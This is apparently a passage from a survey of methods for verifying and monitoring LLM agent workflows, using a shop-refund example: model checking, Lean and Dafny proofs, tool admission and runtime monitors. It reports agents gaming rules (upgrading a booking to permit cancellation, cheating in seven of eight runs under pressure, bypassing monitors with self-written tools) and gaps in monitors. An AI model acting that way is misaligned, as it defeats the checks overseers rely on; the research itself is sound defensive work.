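The returned path, `lookup → pay`, is a counterexample that shows the agent which connection to remove. After the repair, a second search reaches all five nodes without finding a violation.

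The checker has to record pairs of a node and a state, because `pay` is allowed after `check` and forbidden before it. Five nodes and three states give at most 15 pairs, so the search always ends, even if the workflow contains a loop that could run forever. Computer scientists call this kind of exhaustive search model checking.

The checker can only catch errors that show up in the graph. This automaton counts any visit to `check`, whether or not the customer passes. If the agent swapped the two branches after `check` and paid the customers who failed, the graph would have the same nodes and edges, and the checker would report no error.

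### Agentproof

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that builds such graphs automatically from four common agent frameworks. Each framework describes workflows differently, so each needs its own extractor.

| Framework | What the developer writes | How Agentproof builds the graph |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps and connections | Copies them |
| CrewAI | A list of tasks | Makes one node per task and connects them by order, manager or stated dependencies |
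| AutoGen | A team of agents that take turns | Adds an edge for each possible change of speaker |
| Google ADK | Agents nested in sequences, parallel groups and loops | Flattens the nesting into one graph |

Agentproof then runs six structural checks:

1. The workflow can reach every exit from the start.
2. Every step it can reach has a route to some exit.
3. Every step except an exit has a next step.
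4. Every connection that leaves a router, a step that chooses between branches, carries the label "conditional".
5. The workflow contains a step in which a person is involved.
6. Every tool step names its tools.

Agentproof checks for human involvement more strictly when a tool is sensitive, such as `pay`. It deletes all human steps from the graph and tests whether the workflow can still reach the tool. If it can, at least one path to the tool bypasses human approval.

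Xavier and colleagues tried the checks on 18 workflows they had written themselves, deliberately including typical mistakes. Agentproof found structural defects in five. In one, an agent drafted replies to normal-priority emails, but the drafting step had no connection to the sending step, so the replies would never have gone out. Ten workflows lacked a human step, although some had such low stakes that they may not need one. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers show what Agentproof can detect, not how common the mistakes are in practice.

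They also compiled 15 temporal rules into automata and compared the graph search with 180 random runs. The search found the forbidden actions and missing follow-up steps that the runs had exposed, as well as a missing review on a path that no run had taken. Speed isn't a problem, since the structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes. That time doesn't include the temporal rules, but the 18 workflows had at most 12 nodes each and the search never explored more than 24 pairs.

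Agentproof assumes that every branch is possible, so it can report a path that no real case would take. Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. Its extractors can also miss parts of a workflow that do exist. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognises a human step by its name, so it can overlook one called `manager_review`.

The rule language is a more serious limitation. It can't directly express "no payment until the identity check", because it has no way to put "not" before "until" and no operators for the past. One sample policy, meant to require approval for a deployment, is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. Agentproof reports a violation of this rule only if a second deployment occurs before any approval. A workflow that deploys once therefore passes even if it gets approval afterwards or not at all. The rule resembles the weakened refund formula that let an agent pay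 first and check the customer's identity later.

### Workflows built from described blocks

A graph that shows only the steps doesn't show whether they fit together. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) describes each step in advance as a reusable block. The description lists the types of message the block accepts and sends, the stored facts it reads or changes, and the conditions under which it may run. A program then checks any combination of blocks against 12 rules.

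One rule requires a decision step before any strong action, such as banning a user. In the shop, it would prevent a complaint from triggering `pay` directly. Another rule requires an action to affect the right person. If someone reports a post, the penalty must go to the post's author, not the person who reported it. The same rule could catch a workflow that refunds the recipient of a gift instead of the person who paid for it. The rules also require that users can reach an appeal procedure, which they can't if a ban stops them from writing on the appeals page.

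Flandre and colleagues tested the program on 24 correct and 24 faulty workflows for moderating social media and Wikipedia. They also created 168 variants that kept the logic but changed the graph, for instance by splitting one agent's job between two. The program found every planted fault in both sets. The researchers point out that they planted only faults their rules describe, so the result shows that the program applies the rules correctly. It is still unknown how many faults in real workflows the rules would cover.

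### Lean4Agent's proofs

In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prove that every step of a workflow will have what it needs. They use Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The system works in three layers:

1. **Structure.** Lean checks the graph and catches errors such as a step that reads a variable no earlier step has written.
2. **Conditions.** A language model translates each step's instructions into preconditions and postconditions. Lean then checks that the preconditions of each step follow from what earlier steps have established.
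3. **Trajectory.** After a run, Lean, ordinary programs and a model acting as judge compare the record with the postconditions to find the step that went wrong.

The proofs in the second layer depend on an assumption called LLMExec. If Π stands for the facts that hold before a step, LLMExec states that

Π ⊨ precondition ⇒ the step can produce some Π′ with Π′ ⊨ postcondition.

A model that can do a step correctly may still fail at it. If each of ten steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole workflow would succeed only about 60% of the time, even with a complete proof. Dantas and colleagues describe a logic, PCTL, that can state requirements such as "this rule holds with probability at least 0.95". To use it, a checker would need the probability of each outcome, which is hard to know for a workflow that an agent has just written.

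Lean4Agent can still find workflows that are faulty as written. In one workflow for repairing software, a step had to verify the repair using evidence from an earlier step. Each step ran without the earlier conversation, so the evidence wasn't available.

To test whether such faults matter, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they randomly picked three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed, and ran them with five other models. The passing workflows solved 58.3% of 50 hard software repair tasks, compared with 43.5% for the failing ones. On 100 questions about AI papers, the scores were 36.6% and 27.5%. Three workflows per group is a small sample. The passing workflows also tended to have better retry loops, so passing the check may partly be a sign of a well-written workflow rather than the reason it succeeded.

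The translation into conditions was fairly accurate. The researchers examined all 1,460 conditions in these workflows and found 36 errors, none of which had changed a verdict. Most of the errors made a condition too permissive, however, which could let a fault through in another workflow.

A companion program, LeanEvolve, rewrites a workflow after a failed run. On the repair tasks, it raised the success rate from 56.9% to 64.4%, though some of that gain probably comes from the extra attempt. The comparison on the paper questions is fairer because both conditions allowed rewriting, but it used only 20 questions. Rewriting with the third layer's results solved about 7 percentage points more of the initially failed questions than rewriting without them.

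### Soteria: plans that the agent can return to

A workflow can break the shop's refund policy even when every step has what it needs. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks generated plans against such policies, then uses the plan to guide the agent. Many of its examples come from airline customer service.

Each domain needs some preparation. A language model drafts tool contracts and formal rules from the written policy, and people correct them, which took a few hours per domain. Soteria also needs a library of sub-plans, which are verified procedures for standard jobs such as cancelling a reservation. Each sub-plan has its own contract and either completes the request or safely refuses it.

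Soteria then handles a request as follows:

1. A planner model combines tools and sub-plans into a plan, written in a small programming language. Conditions called guards determine which step comes next.
2. Soteria translates the plan into statements for Dafny, a program that tries to prove them.
3. If a proof fails, the planner receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times in the main tests.
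4. An executor model carries out the plan. It sees only the remaining steps, because Soteria removes branches that no longer apply as results come in.

Dafny has to prove three properties. One is that every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition. If Σ(s) stands for everything known at step s, g for the guard, and P(v) for the tool's precondition on its inputs v, this means

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v).

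The plan also must not get stuck, so at least one guard has to be true at each branching point:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.

A plan with one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old would fail this check, because neither branch covers a booking exactly 24 hours old.

Finally, every path through the plan must obey the policy. To prove this, Soteria adds a log of the calls on each path, with their inputs and results. In one example, a plan looked up a reservation, calculated its age and cancelled it if the customer had booked within the past 24 hours. The policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights. The log for the cancelling path didn't contain this check, so Soteria rejected the plan before the agent had called any tool. The rule requires the check to return "true", so a plan that made the check but cancelled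 on the wrong branch would also fail.

When a plan uses a sub-plan, Dafny relies on the sub-plan's contract and doesn't recheck its steps. This makes plans shorter and easier to get right. With GPT-5.4-mini as the planner, 65 of 68 plans passed when sub-plans were available, and 38 of 60 passed without them.

The executor may depart from the plan, so a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. After a blocked call, an agent without a plan has to work out how to continue, but under Soteria, an executor that tries to cancel too early can see from the remaining steps that the flight check is missing, run it and retry the cancellation. If the planner never produced a fully verified plan, the executor gets the best partly verified one, with warnings about the rules that remain unproven. A strict mode permits only the calls that the plan allows next, but it would also block a harmless lookup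 of a second reservation.

### Soteria's effect on task completion

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve longer work with files and documents. They compared it with an agent that had no safeguard and with three systems that check individual calls. NeMo Guardrails uses a model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts apply formal rules. The table shows the safe success rate, the percentage of tasks that an agent completed without breaking a rule. "Best other" is the highest score among the four alternatives.

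| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best other | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

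The large gain for Opus in retail comes mainly from tasks it would otherwise have abandoned. Without a safeguard, it often gathered all the necessary information and then passed the customer to an employee. With a plan, it made the required change in every task that called for one, up from 57%.

No agent under Soteria broke a formal rule, partly because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

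A formal rule can also miss part of the policy. In one run without safeguards, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a trick the policy doesn't permit. Soteria's cancellation rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows as business class, so it appears to allow the trick if the agent looks up the reservation again after the upgrade. Another rule requires a refund amount to come from the reservation, but the check tests only whether the amount depends on a lookup, so the right amount divided by a hundred would pass.

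On Toolathlon, Opus and Haiku completed fewer tasks with Soteria than with no safeguard, counting tasks as completed even if the agent broke rules. Opus's completion rate fell from 30.2% to 18.6%, and Haiku's fell from 16.3% to 9.3%.

The proofs themselves may account for little of the improvement in safe success. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
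|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 32% |
| Verification added | 46% | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 38% |
| Monitor added | 60% | 62% |

The monitor brought the largest gain. No test combined it with an unverified plan, so we can't tell how much verification adds once a monitor is in place.

These results also come from single attempts. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini, with only three revisions allowed per plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria had none.

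Planning makes conversations more expensive, because the planner writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents under Soteria and 3.1 cents without a safeguard. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cut the cost for Opus from 97 to 43 cents.

### Reviewed operations or new code

Soteria's sub-plans let an agent reuse a verified procedure instead of writing a new one. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar approach in particle physics. In 12 of the 31 entries in its survey of physics agents, the agent writes most of the implementation freely. In 8, it calls a limited set of tools that researchers have already validated, so the physicist only has to verify that the agent chose, used and combined them correctly.

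The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether reviewed operations produce better results than free-form code. Menzo and colleagues are still preparing a framework for such comparisons. Soteria's test of sub-plans doesn't make this comparison either, because the agents without sub-plans also had to write in Soteria's restricted language.

Menzo and colleagues consider free-form code appropriate while a method is still changing. Once part of the method is stable, they would turn it into a fixed operation with a version number. They warn that operations from different groups may use different units or approximations. They propose contracts that state these conventions, so that a program can classify each combination of operations as compatible, convertible, incompatible or unresolved. No shared system of this kind exists yet for physics agents.

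### When the agent changes its plan

All of these checks need a finite graph that exists before the run. Agents often choose their next step only after seeing the result of the last one, so a checker may approve a plan that the agent soon abandons.

An agent that replans may write any number of plans over time, but each one is finite, and a program can still check it before the agent acts on it. Soteria does this at every turn of a conversation. Agentproof would have to run again after each change to a workflow, and its developers haven't yet automated this.

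According to the survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a system can try bolder changes to its workflows if it can reject invalid ones quickly and with little compute. The survey also warns that a weak checker can reward brittle tricks. A planner that keeps revising its plan until the checker accepts it might satisfy a badly written formula without following the policy.

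Actions already taken under an earlier plan are harder to account for. Suppose an agent pays a refund under its first plan, then writes a second plan that also contains one payment. Each plan obeys the rule "at most one payment", but running both results in two payments. To catch this, the checker has to start its search of the second plan in the state "already paid".

In Soteria's published encoding, the proof for each plan starts with an empty log, but the monitor checks every new call against all recorded calls, so it would block the second payment. However, the monitor records a call only after the tool returns a result, so it would miss a payment that went through just before a timeout. The shop would still need the `request_id` in its repaired `refund` tool to prevent a second payment.

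New information can also invalidate earlier checks. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) recommends that after a change of plan, an agent first establish which source counts as evidence for the new figures and then verify the affected results again. For example, if a customer sends back only one of two items, the agent has to recalculate the refund before paying it.

Soteria also rejects plans that contain loops. An agent can't write "ask again until the customer sends a photo" as a single plan, so it would have to make a new plan after each reply.

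Verified replanning is therefore a good answer to the objection as long as the agent recombines known tools under written rules and a monitor tracks the whole task. It doesn't cover an agent that writes a new tool partway through the task. Dafny can prove what follows from a tool's contract, but it has to assume that the tool satisfies the contract, and nobody has yet tested whether the new tool does.

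## Testing generated tools and agents before reuse

A flaw in a tool that the shop's agent writes for one case affects only that case if the agent then discards the tool, but carries over to every later case that uses the tool if the agent stores it. Suppose the agent writes `refund_due`, which calculates how much to pay back to the customer's card, and the code doesn't account for vouchers. A customer who paid 40 euros by card and 10 by voucher then gets 50 euros back on the card. If one order in 50 involves a voucher, 1,000 uses will produce about 20 wrong refunds. The agent may also write an exchange tool that calls `refund_due`, which will produce wrong amounts even if its own code is correct.

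In *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build a library of skills over a series of tasks, once an incorrect skill entered the library, agents often repeated its mistake in later tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, however, improved its stored procedures by revising them. Jiang and colleagues warn that errors can compound when skills are used to write other skills.

A single bad entry in an agent's memory can be enough to make it unsafe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that kept notes on past cases and their ratings. Its behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned that refunds bring good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The entry was a note, not a tool, but the agent reused it in the same way.

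### How often self-made tools are unsafe

Shao and colleagues also tested stored tools. They wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each pair aimed at a different type of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive, and could write and save a tool to do it. The second task involved an archive that might contain a file with a path leading outside the target folder, so a careless tool could overwrite a system file. A model judged whether the agent handled the second task safely and, if not, whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the agent used it.

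| Model | Unsafe second tasks | Tool unsafe | Tool safe, use unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The worst model's result was 76%, but the paper's introduction gives the rate as "over 76%", and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats this. The ranking means little, because five cases separate the best model from the worst, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the judge. The table has no comparison with agents that wrote a fresh tool for the second task, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reuse. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so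 the rates don't describe newer models.

A newer study, *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tests a system that writes small programs to check other agents' actions for danger. A model acting as judge searched these programs for ten common classes of vulnerability and found at least one in over 20% of the new tools from DeepSeek and GPT-4o. A separate auditing agent then reviewed the tools and had faulty ones repaired. The share of vulnerable tools fell from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek's programming tools and from 15.9% to 1.9% for GPT-4o's finance tools. This study and the earlier one used different tools and criteria, so we can't tell from comparing them whether models have improved. The judge and the auditor were both language models, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

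Reuse brought only a small benefit in this system. When Yang and colleagues switched off the part that retrieves stored tools and merges them with new ones, the F1 score, which combines missed dangers and false alarms, fell from 0.91 to 0.89. An organisation that can't test tools carefully before storing them might therefore lose little accuracy by discarding each tool after use, though it would have to write a new one every time.

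A tool can also become unsafe when an agent reuses it on a different kind of data. In another of Shao and colleagues' cases, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list of fields such as name and phone number. The agent later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in the age and postcode, which can help to identify a patient.

### Admitting a tool to the library

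The following procedure combines steps from several proposals. None of them measured the whole sequence.

1. The generating agent declares what the tool does. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, requires a list of inputs, outputs, network access and points at which a person must confirm. The shop should add a domain of use, such as "orders from private customers, in euros".
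2. Static analysis examines the code without running it and compares it with the declaration. It would reject a version of `refund_due` that opens an undeclared network connection.
3. The tool runs in a sandbox on tests that the generating agent hasn't seen, because an agent that knows the tests can fit its code to them. A person or a second agent derives them from the specification, including vouchers, partial returns and orders with nothing due. *TRUSS* (2026) uses any violation during such runs to revise the tool before storing it.
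4. The shop repeats a sample of earlier tasks with the new tool in the library and counts the tasks that now fail as well as those that now succeed.
5. The library records the approved code under a version number. Jiang and colleagues recommend that users of a skill stay on a fixed version, so the exchange tool would keep calling version 1 of `refund_due` until someone approves version 2 for it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) also calls for a log of every addition, revision, merger, split and removal.
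6. At first, a person approves each action the tool takes. Under Jiang and colleagues' scheme of trust levels, the tool can earn more freedom through reliable use and loses it after a single safety violation.
7. Any change to the tool, to a service it relies on or to its domain of use triggers a fresh review.

The fourth step matters because an average can hide losses. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared agents' results with and without skills and found that skills turned failure into success in 553 cases and success into failure in 324. The losses cancelled 59% of the gains. Sometimes a skill's description alone appeared to do harm, even though the agent never opened the skill. GRASP, a system the paper cites, admits a skill only if it causes no more than a set number of losses on separate test tasks.

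A review after each change is useful even for a seemingly small repair, because the repair can change more than intended. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) describes an update that affected 4 of a skill's 14 sections. A repair procedure then rewrote all 14 and cut the skill from 2,679 words to 1,450. The prompt specified a local change, but no program enforced this, and the system stored the result without testing it. Even a correct repair can damage something else. In an example from *SKILL-KD* (2026), an edit to a spreadsheet skill fixed a real failure but weakened a bonus calculation that an earlier edit had added.

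A tool may also need retesting when other tools in the library change. *SkillOps* (2026) uses the term "skill technical debt" for defects that break no single skill but cause problems when an agent combines several. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that replacing one skill with another that performs the same operation equally well can break a combination. Those skills were learned inputs to a model, so the result may not apply to ordinary code. Still, it supports testing the exchange tool again when `refund_due` changes.

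Services outside the library also change without notice. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts the outside conditions a skill relies on and checks only those. It detected 76% of known harmful changes and raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. Simpler probes had a false-positive rate of 40%. Because the program missed about a quarter of the harmful changes, the shop should also repeat its tests at regular intervals.

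The agent that generates a tool shouldn't decide whether to admit it for reuse. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused in 7.3% of cases. An explicit instruction to assess safety before building the tool raised this rate to 69.0%, which still let through almost a third. The figures don't measure how many harmless projects the same instruction would block.

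Admission tests also can't prevent an agent from using a safe tool unsafely, which caused almost half of the unsafe results in the table. A check against the tool's declared domain would have flagged the agent's use of the customer-data tool on medical records, but such checks would also delay some harmless reuse. Shao and colleagues propose that a second model reassess a tool whenever an agent reuses it in a new context, but they didn't test this.

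### Eight successes in a row

A function like `refund_due` gives the same answer whenever it receives the same order. An agent that calls a model may pass a test today and fail it tomorrow. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of the same task. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds in 95% of single trials has a probability of about 0.66 (0.95⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, which is its pass^8 score. If eight customers make the same request, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the agent fails at least one of them. To raise pass^8 to 95%, the agent would have to succeed in 99.4% of single trials.

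An average success rate of 95% over many tasks can also come from an agent that always completes 95% of the tasks and never completes the other 5%. Its average pass^8 is 0.95. The shop can find the tasks that always fail and give them to employees, which it can't do if any task may fail at random. A tester has to run each task several times to tell the two patterns apart.

### What tests and proofs cover

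Tests check only a sample of a tool's behaviour. If `refund_due` handles 59 randomly chosen orders correctly, the shop can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 5% of such orders, because a tool that failed on 5% would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing all 59 tests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Random orders rarely include the unusual or hostile inputs that expose security flaws, so the shop also needs tests designed for those inputs.

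A proof covers all of a tool's behaviour, but only within a model of the tool and its surroundings. A checker could prove that, for every order in the model, `refund_due` never returns more than the customer paid by card. But if the model omits vouchers, every order total in it equals the card payment. The proof would be correct, but the real tool would still pay out vouchers as money.

Both methods are in use. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists systems that run unit tests in a sandbox, such as the Minecraft agent Voyager. It also describes SemiA, which translates a skill's instructions and code into logical rules and checks them against safety requirements. Other systems rely on a second model or a human reviewer. For `refund_due`, it would make sense to prove the simple upper limit and test whether the model of an order leaves anything out.

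### Held-out tests for generated agents

A meta-agent usually improves its designs by scoring them on test questions, so the winning design may do better on those questions than on new ones. The Meta-Agent Challenge, which Lu and colleagues published in June 2026, therefore separates development from verification. During development, the coding agent submits versions of its new agent to a scoring service, learns which problems each version solved, and revises the design. When time runs out, a program searches the workspace for rule violations, runs the finished agent on hidden problems, and grades the answers.

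The few generated agents that beat the human-built baseline mostly did so by small margins. The largest lead was for a command-line agent generated by Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 0.393 compared with 0.326 for the baseline. The three science agents generated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.565, 0.585 and 0.000. A hidden test makes such variation less harmful, because the shop can discard the third agent and lose only the cost of designing it. If the shop generated a new agent for each customer and used it untested, some customers would get an agent like the third.

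Lu and colleagues tested the auditing agent that looked for cheating by withholding a resource that the coding agents needed. The coding agents then broke the rules in seven of eight runs, and the auditor's verdicts matched a person's in all eight. A high score under such pressure is weak evidence unless the agent cannot access the tests and someone also examines how it earned the score.

The score may also omit important requirements, such as refusing harmful requests. Shao and colleagues let a program optimise a workflow for a coding benchmark. The best version used a harmless-looking process of making three attempts and picking one, but the system's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% before optimisation to 5.6% afterwards. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which was often the more harmful one. Admission tests therefore have to cover requirements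 that the search didn't optimise.

### Whether free design pays for itself

In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) examined the kind of search that Hu and colleagues introduced. They used four sets of questions and varied which earlier designs the meta-agent saw before writing the next one.

| Source of the agent | Average score on held-out questions |
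|---|---|
| Best hand-designed starting agent | 49.0% |
| Search that shows all earlier designs | 52.2% |
| Search that shows the seven best designs | 55.2% |
| Search that shows only the seven starting agents | 55.9% |

Showing the meta-agent all its earlier designs, as Hu and colleagues did, worked worse than showing it none of them. The study also illustrates why held-out questions matter. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the best agent from the second search in the table scored 76.6% on the questions used to select it and 65.8% on new ones, though the new questions may have been somewhat harder.

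The designed agents also tended to succeed on the same questions, even though they could be written with any code, so keeping several and choosing one for each question would bring limited gains.

To see whether the gains justify the expense, let C₀ be the cost of the search, c the cost of running the new agent on one question and a its accuracy, with c′ and a′ for the existing agent. After n questions, the new agent is cheaper per correct answer if

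(C₀ + n·c) / (n·a) < c′ / a′.

In an invented example, a search costs 50 euros, the old and new agents each cost 2 cents per question, and the new agent raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. The search pays for itself after 20,000 questions, when the total cost per correct answer falls to the old agent's 2.5 cents. If the new agent costs 2.5 cents per question, the search never pays for itself, because each correct answer costs 2.8 cents even without the cost of the search.

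El and colleagues found a break-even point of about 15,000 questions on two of the four sets and none on the other two. These results are based on three runs per method, with older models and prices. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and leaves out human review, which is especially necessary for free-form code. For a shop with a few hundred refunds a month, such a search would probably not be worth the money.

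Restricting the design of generated agents might reduce their capability only slightly. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the best agents for reasoning tasks made several attempts in parallel and took a majority vote. The best agents for software and terminal tasks ran a simple loop with a few tools. Developers could supply all of these as ready-made parts.

### Agents assembled from declared parts

In *Confucius Code Agent*, a fixed loop calls the model and passes each proposed action to an extension, a module with typed settings that handles a job such as editing files or running commands. The developer confirms a specification that lists the new agent's extensions and tests. A reviewer can tell from the list of extensions what kinds of action the agent can take, but would have to read all the code of an agent with a free-form `solve` method to learn the same thing.

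The list can still grow, because the meta-agent can propose new tool wrappers if the agent fails its tests. Each wrapper would need to go through admission like any other generated tool.

The restricted design still allowed the meta-agent to make improvements. On 100 software repair tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 51% with the meta-agent's refined tool handling and 44% with simple tools. One refinement was an error message that appears when an edit doesn't match the file and shows the model the closest match and how to correct the request. With GPT-5.2, the full system solved 59% of 731 tasks, compared with 56% for OpenAI's own agent software.

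The paper doesn't compare Confucius with a meta-agent that writes free code, and the Meta-Agent Challenge used different tasks and models, so how much the extensions reduce capability is unknown. The developer's confirmation is also limited, because a developer who forgets about vouchers will approve a specification that doesn't mention them, and the finished agent may then pass every test in the specification.

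## Enforcing rules at run time and the effect on task success

An agent that has passed every test can still propose a wrong refund when it serves real customers. A runtime monitor checks each proposed action before it takes effect, which gives the shop another chance to stop the refund.

### One refund call

Suppose the agent proposes to refund 5000 cents on order A17. The monitor handles the call in three steps.

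1. **Trigger.** The call to `refund` activates the rules that the shop has attached to refunds. Looking up an order would not activate them.
2. **Condition.** The monitor tests each rule against the proposed inputs, the record of earlier calls and the shop's database. It checks whether the customer has passed the identity check, whether 5000 cents is the sum due, and whether the sum is above 100 euros.
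3. **Response.** The monitor allows the call, blocks it, asks a person or repairs it.

| Situation | Response | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Identity confirmed, 50 euros due | Allow | `refund` runs, and the monitor records the call and its result |
| No identity check | Block | The agent receives an error message and has to find another step |
| Identity confirmed, but the refund is 120 euros | Ask a person | The call waits for an employee's decision |
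| 50 euros due, but the agent wrote 50 cents | Repair | The monitor inserts the sum from the database |

A blocked agent may give up on a refund that the customer should get. Asking a person avoids this but takes an employee's time. A repair is quick, but if the amount in the database is out of date, the monitor itself causes a wrong payment.

Agents that write their own tools can also bypass rules attached to tool names. If the agent writes `quick_refund`, which contacts the payment service directly, a rule attached to the name `refund` never applies. The shop should therefore put the monitor in front of the payment service, since every payment has to go through it.

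### AgentSpec's rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, turned this pattern into a small language. Their main example asks the user to confirm a bank transfer to anyone outside the family. A similar rule for the shop would be:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger refund
check over_100_euros
enforce user_inspection
end
```

A rule with several conditions takes effect only when all of them hold. It can then trigger one of four responses. `stop` ends the task, `user_inspection` asks a person, and `invoke_action` runs an action chosen in advance. `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it was about to break and lets it propose something else.

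A shop manager can read such a rule, but its exact meaning depends on `over_100_euros`, an ordinary Python function. If the function compares an amount in cents with 100, every refund above one euro goes to an employee.

The tests used models and agents that are now out of date. One code-writing agent received risky instructions from 25 categories. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The paper gives a detection rate above 90%, which is correct if you leave out two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the requested fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one in six alarms was false.

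The rules stopped a household robot from carrying out any hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, a self-driving system obeyed the traffic laws every time. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run of the code agent or the robot.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results show what the language can express but are weaker evidence about risks that nobody has described. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 write rules, which caught 87% of the risky code. However, one of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, which would also stop it from watering a plant.

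### How Agent-C looks for a permitted call

AgentSpec's Python functions can examine earlier actions, but a programmer has to write that logic. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which has operators such as `Before` and `After` for the order of calls. Under one rule, an agent may open an order only after it has found the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. Agent-C checks ownership in the shop's database because the conversation may not contain that information.

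In one of the paper's tests, a simulated customer asks for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase, and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. The policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt and still tried to pay the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the case goes as follows:

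1. The model generates a refund call that names the PayPal account.
2. Agent-C looks up the order and finds that the customer paid by credit card.
3. It translates the rules, the record of past calls and the new call into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether they can all be true together.
4. They can't, so Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.
5. The agent passes the case to an employee.

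If τ is the record so far, e the proposed call and Ψ the set of rules, Agent-C permits e only if the solver finds that

⟦τ :: e⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable.

Here τ :: e is the record with the new call added at the end, and the double brackets stand for translation into logic. The formula is satisfiable if at least one continuation of the record obeys all the rules. A rule such as "after opening a case, close it" doesn't prevent the agent from opening a case, since the agent can still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the case still open, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error, but it can't force the model to close the case.

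How the model produces another call depends on whether Agent-C can access its token probabilities. With open-weight models, Agent-C builds on constrained decoding by returning to the point where the model began to write the tool's name and making the rejected choice less likely. With closed models, Agent-C usually lacks these probabilities and has to resend the whole prompt. In both cases, the model gets an error message if it hasn't produced a permitted call after a set number of attempts.

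In tests with the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent followed every rule under both methods. It completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C went back within the output, compared with 36.5% when Agent-C repeated the prompt. Going back also reduced the number of tokens generated by 40%.

### What the guarantee assumes

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the rules before a call, it also satisfies them after any call that Agent-C permits. The proof applies to a fixed set of tools, so it doesn't cover a tool that the agent writes during the task. It also assumes that no other program changes the database in the meantime. Two agents working on the same order could violate this assumption.

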